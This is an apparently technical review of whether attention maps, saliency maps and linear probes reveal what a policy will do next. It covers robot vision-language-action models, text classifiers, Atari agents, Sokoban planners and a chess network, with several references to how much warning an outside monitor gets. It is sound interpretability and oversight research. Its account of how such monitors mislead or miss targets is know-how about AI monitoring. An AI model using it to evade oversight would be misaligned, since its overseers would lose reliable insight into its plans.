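One result shows why such experiments are hard to interpret. When Shi and colleagues stopped π0.5's image and instruction tokens from attending to each other, success on LIBERO-10 fell to zero. When they also blocked the action tokens' attention to the text, success rose to 71.5%. Blocking more attention can't have restored missing information, so the first intervention must have lowered success for another reason, perhaps by giving the action tokens text representations unlike any in training.

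The experiments show that π0.5's actions depend on attention to the image. But because they blocked every patch at once, they don't show whether greater attention to the bowl makes the arm more likely to choose it. Hiding individual objects is a more specific test. When Shi and colleagues painted over the target in the background colour, π0.5's success fell by 76 percentage points on average. A coarse mosaic, which preserves the object's rough shape and position, reduced success by 29 points. For OpenVLA, hiding the robot reduced success by 69 points, compared with 48 for hiding the target. This makes it less surprising that OpenVLA's attention often peaked on the robot or an object.

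Shi and colleagues then changed the object named in the instructions to see whether the robot would change course. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" cut success from 75% to 30%, and replacing "book" with "mug" cut it from 90% to 30%. But success rose from 55% to 60% when "ketchup" replaced "tomato sauce", and fell only from 100% to 90% when "milk" replaced "butter". The researchers conclude that the policy often stays with the original task despite the change. These episodes would be a good test of attention, since the named object and the one the arm reaches for can differ, but the researchers compared attention with object positions only in ordinary LIBERO-10 episodes.

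### Attention to later actions in a chunk

Each action in a chunk has its own attention weights. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that the weights for later actions mostly become less specific instead of pointing to later targets. They studied a version of π0.5 that predicts 50 actions from 768 image tokens and 200 text tokens. In the middle and deeper layers, the first few actions attended mainly to the text. Later actions attended more to the image, but their attention spread over nearly all of it.

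Xu and colleagues measured the spread by entropy. If $p_{j,i}$ is the share of attention that action $j$ gives to token $i$, averaged over heads and layers, the entropy is

$$\mathcal{E}_j = -\sum_{i=1}^{968} p_{j,i}\ln p_{j,i}.$$

Attention entropy is 0 if all the attention falls on one token, 2.3 if it is split evenly among ten, and 6.88 if it is split evenly among all 968. Entropy rose along the chunk and then levelled off, sooner when the robot was about to grasp something than when it was making a broad approach. Attention is therefore focused for fewer of the upcoming actions just before a grasp, when the target matters most.

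Errors were also larger when entropy was high. Xu and colleagues compared predicted actions with recorded human demonstrations and found that the average squared error in the quarter of cases with the highest entropy was 10.4 times that in the rest. The relationship was weak for individual actions, with a correlation of 0.19, but it remained after they accounted for an action's position in the chunk.

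They used this to decide how many actions the robot should carry out before taking a new observation. Their rule cuts the chunk once entropy stays above 95% of its maximum and stops changing much. In ten simulated tasks, the robot carried out about 18 of the 50 actions on average and succeeded in 62.9% of trials, compared with 61.6% for the best fixed length, ten actions. In three tasks with a real robot, success rose from 51.7% with the best fixed length to 61.7%. Entropy therefore seems useful for judging how long a plan remains reliable, which is a separate question from which object the robot will reach for.

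These results do not contradict those for KNOWS, because the average over heads and layers could hide one head that stays focused on the target. They do show how much attention goes to the image, which the KNOWS map leaves out. KNOWS applies the softmax to the image patches alone, so the weights on the image always add up to 1, even if the head gave most of its attention to the text. A strong peak on the bowl may therefore represent a small part of the head's attention.

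The spread of attention also limits what an observer can learn about later steps. If the weights for action 40 cover almost the whole image, they don't identify the object the arm will be near by then. In Bolla's LIBERO experiments, π0.5 predicted only ten actions, or half a second of movement, so even a perfect readout of the whole chunk would give little warning. An observer could get earlier warning from a head that settles on an object at the start of a reach and stays there, because one reach can last for many chunks. None of these studies measured how long before the grasp a head settles on the object.

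## Why can attention and saliency maps mislead?

An attention weight gives the size of one token's share in the mix but not what that share contains. A large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to a head's output, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Suppose a robot policy has to decide whether to reach left, and it puts a weight of 0.9 on a plate and 0.1 on a bowl. Let $u_i$ be how strongly the value vector of object $i$ pushes up the score for reaching left, with $u = 0$ for the plate and $u = 5$ for the bowl. The score is

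$$s = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5.$$

The bowl supplies the whole score, although the plate would look nine times as bright on an attention map.

The plate contributes nothing to the score but still affects it, because the attention weights must sum to 1. If someone removed the plate and all the attention went to the bowl, the score would rise from 0.5 to 5. So even in this small example, a test that adds up contributions can disagree with a test that removes objects.

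### The dispute over text classifiers

The argument about whether attention explains a network's output began with programs that classify text. Most of them used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then combined those vectors into one. Papers often showed the attention weights as a heatmap over the text, which implied that the brightest words were the reasons for the classification.

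In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that implication on film reviews, news articles, medical notes and question answering. They compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word was left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For film reviews, the average τ between attention and the gradient was 0.37, which means they ordered about 69% of pairs the same way. The average τ between attention and the leave-one-out measure was about 0.30. For messages about hockey and baseball, τ was only around 0.1.

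Noise can lower τ, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, because a long review has many words that hardly matter and their ranking is close to random. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leaving words out, and those two measures agreed better with each other than with attention on nearly every dataset. Agreement with attention also rose when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler encoder that handles each word separately. For film reviews, τ between attention and the gradient rose to about 0.65.

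Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to the word "waste" and gave an output of 0.01, where 1 means positive. Weights concentrated on the word "was" also gave 0.01, and shuffling changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that a heatmap highlighting "waste" is misleading if one highlighting "was" fits the output equally well.

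This can happen because a recurrent network can copy the gist of a review into the vector of every word. If every word then pushes the score by 3, the sum above is 3 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse. One exception in the data fits this account. In the notes of patients with diabetes, a few words were strong evidence for the diagnosis, and shuffling the attention changed the output a great deal.

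*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, which is an easier test than whether they rank the original words. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. It usually did not, even in models that attended to ten or fewer sentences. Removing the most attended vector did generally change the output probabilities more than removing a random one, so the weights were not arbitrary.

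Serrano and Smith next removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted class changed. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than a random order, but it did much worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention predicts importance noisily and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

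### What the reply rescued

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments that altered attention. A network computes its attention weights using components trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they did not show that any network would produce those alternatives. The average film review in the dataset has 179 words and the output is a single number, so there are many ways to reach the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

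Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks need attention at all. When they forced all attention weights to be equal, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at best 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. Shuffling the weights of a network that does equally well without learned attention can't reveal much about networks that rely on it, so they dropped the two news datasets.

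On the other four datasets, they trained a whole network to imitate the original's outputs while making its attention as different as possible. On each one, they obtained a network with clearly different attention and about the same F1 score, but attention could vary considerably less freely than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

Their most informative test used a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. They fixed the weights it gave to the words and compared four sources for those weights. The table gives the F1 score for each.

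| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Attention of the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Attention of the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights did better than both equal weights and the weights that the simple network learned on its own. The imitating network's attention weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the label, and another predictor can use that information.

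This means attention can still be a source of information, which is what anyone predicting a target needs. It doesn't show that the heatmap explains why the network gave its answer, since networks with quite different attention still reached nearly the same outputs. How much attention can vary without changing the output may depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the method failed to produce different attention. A robot policy outputs a whole chunk of motor commands, which probably leaves less room for attention to vary than a single yes-or-no score does, but none of these papers tested a robot policy.

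### Attention has no sign

An attention weight is never negative, even when the input it applies to lowers the output's score. Suppose the plate gets a weight of 0.6 and the bowl gets 0.4, and that before weighting, the plate changes the score for reaching left by −2 and the bowl changes it by 5. Their weighted contributions are −1.2 and 2.0, so the score is 0.8. The arm may well go left, even though the plate, which got the most attention, lowered the score for going left.

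Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They took the input $x^*$ with the largest weight, removed it, and computed the change in the network's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

If $\Delta C$ is negative, confidence rose after the removal, so the input had been lowering confidence in the answer. With raw attention, this happened for 31% of restaurant and business reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. The image figure matters most here because a robot's inputs are also regions of a picture.

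Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing inputs to reduce the effect of unfamiliar pictures. They found that multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which can be positive or negative, lowered the three violation rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. This suggests that unfamiliar pictures were not the only cause of the violations, since a better ranking removed nearly all of them. Multiplying attention by the length of the vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, did not help, because neither attention weights nor lengths can be negative.

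The missing sign is a serious problem for an observer who wants to know a robot's next target. A policy may attend strongly to a bottle because the arm has to go around it, and on an attention map that bottle looks the same as one the arm is about to grasp. The KNOWS filter stops protecting whatever object it identifies as the target, so mistaking an obstacle for the target is the most serious error it can make.

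Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically what attention leaves out. They studied a text classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output, which is simple enough for exact formulas. The gradient with respect to a word has two parts, both proportional to the word's attention weight. One is the effect of changing the word's content. The other arises because a changed word also attracts a different amount of attention. In the notation of the robot example, if $z_i$ is the matching score that the softmax turns into the weight $\alpha_i$, this second effect is

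$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_i} = \alpha_i\,(u_i - s).$$

For the plate and bowl at the start of this section, the result is $0.9 \times (0 - 0.5) = -0.45$ for the plate and $0.1 \times (5 - 0.5) = 0.45$ for the bowl. More attention to the plate would lower the score by as much as more attention to the bowl would raise it, which a reader couldn't tell from the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 alone.

Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar formula for LIME, a method that repeatedly deletes random words from a text and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. LIME's score for a word is roughly the word's attention weight times its push on the output, minus the same product for the blank that replaces it. The formula holds for long texts in which no word takes a large share of the attention, so it omits the competition between plate and bowl.

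Both formulas include the output layer, which attention maps leave out. If that layer cancels a word's value vector, the word has no direct influence, however much attention it gets. Lopardo and colleagues therefore prefer gradients and deletions to attention, though they consider no method entirely satisfactory. Their proofs cover only a single layer, while transformers have many layers.

### Mixing across layers

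In the later layers of a transformer, the vector at an image patch also contains information from other patches. Suppose that in one layer the vector at the bowl's patch takes 0.3 of its content from the bowl and 0.7 from the plate, while the plate's vector keeps only its own content. In the next layer, the action token puts 0.9 of its attention on the bowl's patch and 0.1 on the plate's. The bowl's share of the result is $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, and the plate's share is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.73$. An attention map of the second layer would highlight the bowl, though nearly three quarters of the content came from the plate.

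Serrano and Smith saw signs of this in their classifiers. They had to remove far fewer items to change the predicted class when the encoder could mix a word only with its close neighbours than when a recurrent encoder mixed the whole text. The recurrent encoder had apparently spread the evidence over many positions.

Attention rollout is meant to undo the mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, as in the calculation with 0.27 and 0.73. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), rollout tracks a model's predictions better than raw attention does. But it still leaves out the value vectors and everything the network does between attention layers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout with the effect of masking each word in BERT, an early transformer for text. The correlation was 0.08 on short film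 reviews and 0.04 on long ones.

Using gradients doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, scored −0.05 and 0.00 in the same test. The best method scored 0.52 and 0.26. It passes credit backwards through the value vectors while holding the attention weights fixed, so it tracks the content that attention moves rather than the attention itself. Masking single words is also an imperfect standard, because if two words carry the same evidence, each can look unimportant while the other remains.

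### Averaging over heads

An observer must combine a layer's heads or choose among them. Suppose one head out of eight gives the bowl an attention weight of 0.8 and the plate 0.1, while each of the other seven gives the bowl 0.05 and the plate 0.25. Averaging over heads gives 0.14 for the bowl and 0.23 for the plate, so the plate ranks first. Taking the maximum over heads ranks the bowl first, with 0.8 to the plate's 0.25. Both methods are common, but neither accounts for which heads most affect the later layers.

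Strong attention is a poor guide to a head's importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers disabled heads one at a time. The heads with the highest attention weights were not always the most important. Heads that attended strongly to the neighbouring word were among the least important, while some with lower attention were essential for rare words. The head that KNOWS uses was selected because it attended to the current target in four episodes. This is a sensible way to find a predictor, but the policy might reach for the same objects with that head disabled. The attention knockouts in robot policies blocked whole groups of tokens and did not test single heads.

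### Positions that collect attention

The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even when no token is useful to that head. Trained transformers tend to put the surplus weight on a few positions with little content, which researchers call attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists the first token and punctuation as sinks in language models, and background patches in image models. Sinks also form on image patches with little information in models that handle both images and text, according to the literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026). VLAs are built on such models, so a robot policy may well have sinks too.

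A head can give a sink a large attention weight but take little information from it if the sink's value vector is small. In BERT, the tokens that separate passages of text get very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The large weight and short vector largely cancel, so separators add little to the output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports the same short vectors in models of different designs and sizes.

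However, sinks are not completely empty. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) finds that their value vectors, though small, have a regular structure. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) argue that sinks suppress information, because their vectors point away from those of other tokens and cancel some of the drift that builds up from many small attention weights. A sink can therefore affect the output a good deal even when the output isn't about it.

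Cunningham and Cirone also offer a replacement for the raw weight. If $o_i$ is the output at position $i$ and $\tilde v_j$ the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output transformation, the token's contribution is

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j).$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the vector and its direction compared with the output. Contributions sum to 1 and can be negative. In the example with pushes of −2 and 5, the contributions are −1.5 for the plate and 2.5 for the bowl.

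One study compared four measures by using each to rank tokens in four language models of seven to eight billion parameters. It then deleted the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention gave the worst ranking, and contributions gave the best. Sinks were exempt from deletion, so they alone can't account for raw attention's poor result.

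If an attention sink fell on the edge of a plate in a robot's attention map, the plate would look like a target in frame after frame. An observer could check for this by giving the policy the same scene with an instruction that names a different target. The bright patch should move if it follows the target and will probably stay if it is a sink.

### Saliency maps of Atari agents

Saliency maps avoid some of these problems because they measure the effect of changing the picture. In the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, the locally blurred image is a blend of the original frame and a blurred copy:

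$$I'_{ij} = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + \mathrm{blur}(I) \odot M_{ij},$$

where $M_{ij}$ is a soft spot centred on $(i,j)$ and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The blur removes detail without leaving a hard edge, so the network becomes less certain of what is at that location. Greydanus and colleagues made one map for the choice of action and another for the agent's estimate of future reward.

These maps can reveal a dependence that researchers already know about. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with extra pixels that indicated an expert's move, and the maps highlighted those pixels. It is harder to infer from a highlighted region what the agent has learned.

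In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about game-playing agents, with 46 such claims in total. Every claim was based on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the bright areas of the map, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test even in principle, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

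Atrey and colleagues proposed a fixed form for such claims: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, and this leads to a certain behaviour. They wrote three hypotheses in this form by watching their own agent play and choosing striking or popular interpretations of its saliency maps, rather than taking the hypotheses directly from the survey.

The experiments used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. Toybox changes the game's state and then draws the frame as usual, so every altered picture, unlike a blurred frame, could in principle occur in the game. The experiments tested three kinds of saliency map, including that of Greydanus and colleagues, on agents trained for Breakout and Amidar.

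In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which lets the ball bounce around behind it. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, suggesting that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and, in other tests, mirrored them or moved the ball and paddle as well. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right, so the brightness depended heavily on location.

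In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own figure, so the agent may have been using the score to tell where it was on its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, mostly because it died earlier, but the brightness of the score stayed close to its usual pattern. The correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one of the four was statistically significant.

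The map correctly indicated that the agent was sensitive to the score, since changing the score changed the agent's play. But the map looked almost the same whether the agent was doing well or about to die.

The third hypothesis was that enemies become salient when they are close, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues had formed this impression by watching the maps, but their tests did not support it. Over 1,000 recorded frames, the relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness on the map was weak, and its direction differed from enemy to enemy. When they moved enemies nearer or farther away, the correlation was within 0.07 of zero for all five enemies.

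The tests did not support any of the three hypotheses in its original form. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those by other means. That seems right, though the study covers one training method, two games and hypotheses the researchers chose themselves. The Breakout result also depends on what one expects an agent to learn. An agent that aims at tunnels only in the part of the wall where it usually digs them would fail the test, but the bright area on the saliency map might correctly show where it sends the ball in an ordinary game.

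### Randomising the network

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested this on image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downward, and recomputed the maps. Plain gradient maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant popular for its crisp pictures, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. They mostly traced the edges in the image, which people easily mistake for a sensible explanation because objects have edges.

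*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) applied the check to agents for four Atari games. The saliency maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the weights of the output layer, which converts the network's internal representation of the game into action scores.

A short calculation shows why. Let $\delta$ be the change that a blur causes in the vector entering the output layer. If that layer has $m$ outputs and independent random weights $W$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

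$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W\delta \rVert^2 = m\,\sigma^2\,\lVert \delta \rVert^2.$$

On average, the map keeps the same pattern of bright and dark areas as the changes one layer below, whatever the random weights are. Summing over all actions discards most of the information about which action the network prefers. Huber and colleagues could fix this problem by measuring the effect on a specific action instead.

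An object may therefore be bright on the map because the network registers it clearly, not because the agent is going for it. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on every layer and still highlight an object other than the agent's target.

### Can people predict an agent from its map?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without training in AI watch an agent play a simple strategy game and predict its next action at a series of decision points. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw saliency maps, bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each action, or both. The researchers also scored how well participants described the agent's decision-making.

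Only the group that saw both saliency maps and bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. In a fuller 2020 report, the team added that the combination placed a heavy mental load on participants. At some decision points, those who saw both predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group, so understanding an agent better in general evidently doesn't guarantee better predictions of its next move.

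*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) later found a similar result with agents that play Pac-Man, although participants judged the agents' strategies instead of predicting single moves. Choosing informative scenes to show participants helped them considerably, but adding saliency maps to the scenes made no significant difference in most comparisons.

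These studies measure what people can learn from a map at a glance, and a trained classifier might learn more. Wiegreffe and Pinter's table suggests this, since their simple network made good use of attention weights that were not a faithful explanation. Similarly, the brightness around a Breakout tunnel might predict quite well where the agent will send the ball next, as long as the tunnel is in its usual place. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks, the brightness changed although the tunnel was still there, so there is no reason to expect a rule fitted to ordinary games to keep working after such a change.

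## How far ahead can a game-playing agent's moves be read?

In a board game, researchers can train a probe to predict a particular move that the agent will make many steps later, whereas a saliency map can at best mark a place on the screen. The most thorough experiments of this kind use Sokoban, a puzzle in which a figure walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four marked goal squares. The figure can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Because a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable, an agent has a reason to work out a route before it moves.

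*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). The agent learned from rewards alone over 250 million moves, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game's rules. Its network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 grid. Before each move, the network updates these numbers three times, in passes called ticks, and carries them over to the next move.

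### From single squares to a route

Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe and applied them to each square separately. One predicts which way the agent will next push a box off the square. The other predicts which side the agent will next step onto the square from. Each has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". The researchers found the correct answers by letting the episode finish and looking back at what the agent did.

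Suppose a box stands on B2, the goal square is D4, and the agent is on A2. The box probe might give these answers, with a dot for "never":

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | · | · | · | · | · |
| **2** | · | → | → | ↓ | · |
| **3** | · | · | · | ↓ | · |
| **4** | · | · | · | · | · |

Each prediction covers one square, and together they form a route. The arrows on B2 and C2 take the box right to D2, and the downward arrows on D2 and D3 take it to D4. The agent's route is longer because the agent has to walk around the box before pushing it down. From A2, the agent goes right, right, up, right, down and down. The second probe should therefore output "left" for B2, C2 and D1, "below" for C1, and "above" for D2 and D3.

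If the box probe predicted "never" for D2, the chain would break in the middle. Bush and colleagues often found such gaps, although the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to goal squares. The box map also leaves out the order of the pushes. With four boxes on the board, it can show where each one will go but not which one the agent will push first.

Accuracy would be a misleading score for these probes, because the agent leaves many squares alone. If "never" is correct for 90% of squares, a probe that always answers "never" is right 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues instead used macro F1, which computes an F1 score for each of the five answers and averages them. That probe would get 0.95 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, an average of 0.19.

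Across 1,000 new episodes, the probes scored far higher than baseline probes given the raw board. Giving a probe the activations of nine neighbouring squares instead of one hardly improved its score, so most of the information about a square's future is stored at that square. The baseline improved considerably with the wider view, but it was still a weak comparison, because a linear rule that sees at most nine squares has little chance of working out a route across the whole board. The comparison shows that the network has worked out some of the route, but an outside predictor that sees the whole board might be able to do the same.

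### When the route becomes readable

The route takes time to form. When Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows tick by tick, they saw several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the goal squares. In some levels, the arrows first traced a short path that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. In others, the agent reassigned a box to a different goal square. A larger test supports these individual examples. The researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes' macro F1 rose over those ticks. An observer who reads the network at the start will often get a route that the agent later abandons.

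In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and measured how far ahead its settled route extends on hard levels. Their box probe had an F1 score of 0.864 and correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Fifty steps is a long way ahead in this game, since half the levels in the ordinary training set have solutions of 30 steps or fewer. The data excluded the first five steps of each episode, when the plan was still forming.

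Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the next box, the agent's most literal next target. It had an F1 score of 0.742, and a probe for the next goal square scored 0.543. Scores for different questions aren't strictly comparable, but the paths of the boxes seem to have been easier to read than the order in which the agent would deal with them.

The agent's behaviour sometimes suggests that its plan is unfinished. Early in a level, it may walk in a small loop, although every step slightly reduces its reward. At the start of these loops, the box probe's F1 score was 0.51, compared with 0.68 at the same point in other episodes. The score rose by 0.0096 per step during the loops, compared with 0.0060 otherwise. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. The agent apparently looped to gain computing time,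 so a route decoded during a loop may be less reliable.

### Editing the route

To test whether the decoded route influences the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to the activations at the start of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate in percent for these edits and for random vectors of similar length.

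| Route and edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

At most layers, the random vectors worked in nearly a third of cases, presumably because almost any disturbance on the short route can push the agent off it. The probe vectors did much better, so the activations they change must help determine the route. The levels were simple, though, and the researchers drew 25 of each type by hand and made the rest by rotating and reflecting those.

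Taufeeque and colleagues needed a more precise edit to change the agent's behaviour on standard hard levels. If $h$ is the vector of activations and $p$ the probe's weights for the desired direction, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}.$$

If the score is 4 and $\alpha$ is 30, the edit adds 26 to bring the score up to $\alpha$. It also sets the scores of the other directions to zero.

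Edits made with the box probe had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have stranded a box. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The probe for the agent's own steps predicted its path fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.723, but edits made with it succeeded in only 7.1% and 20.7% of cases on the same two measures. Even after a successful edit, the agent usually found a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped intervening.

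### Channels that hold the path

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and each of these numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map called a channel. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that many can be read without a probe. In some, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. Others show pushes in the other directions or the agent's own steps. In all, 59 channels hold parts of routes.

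Some of these channels are most informative about the next ten steps, while others predict moves from then to the end of the episode. The long-term channels matter when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the later move until the first box has passed, and then the short-term channel for that move becomes active. Eight other channels hold only the next action. Four of them mark it at the agent's square, and the other four spread it over the board, where the network's output stage uses it. These eight channels predict the next action almost perfectly but nothing beyond it, so a monitor using them would get almost no lead time.

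The earlier probes were poor tools for editing because they also drew on channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the ones that matter. Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe. For the agent's own steps, direct editing worked in 53.2% of cases and the probe in 20.7%. Editing the channels that spread the next action over the board worked in 99.7%. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

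Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network builds a route. In the small level above, the box on B2 would activate the channel for "right" on its own square. Some of the network's weights copy that activation one square to the right at each update, while others extend the path backward from the goal square, from D4 to D3 and then D2. The weights that let a path turn are weaker, so paths mostly continue straight until something blocks them. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.

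The box on B2 could equally well go down twice and then right twice. In a level with two such routes, both were active at first. Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, and by the second step of the episode the slightly stronger route had eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Before one route is eliminated, even a perfect readout would show both, so an observer would have to wait to learn which one the agent will take.

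The account is incomplete because 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning, but the main mechanisms also appeared in four other, separately trained networks.

### Looking ahead in chess

Unlike Sokoban, chess has an opponent, so every plan depends on the opponent's replies. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network chooses a move in a single pass. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

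The researchers counted each side's turn as one move, so the first move is the network's own, the second is the opponent's reply and the third is the network's follow-up. They started from 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and kept about 22,500 that the network could solve but a smaller version could not. They then trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It compares the activations $h_y$ at each square $y$ with those at $a$, the square where the first move lands:

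$$\Pr(y \mid a) \propto \exp\!\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_a\right),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are matrices learned by the probe. It was right in 92% of positions, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

The comparison with a random network shows that the probe did not work out the move by itself, but it doesn't test whether the move could be predicted without looking inside the network. A strong chess program could find each puzzle's best line from the board alone, so an observer who only wanted to predict the third move could run one instead. The probe's results do give researchers some evidence about how the network chooses its moves.

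Jenner and colleagues showed with activation patching that the network uses this information. They made a small change to the board that affected the network's choice but hardly affected the smaller version's. They then patched in activations from the altered board, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

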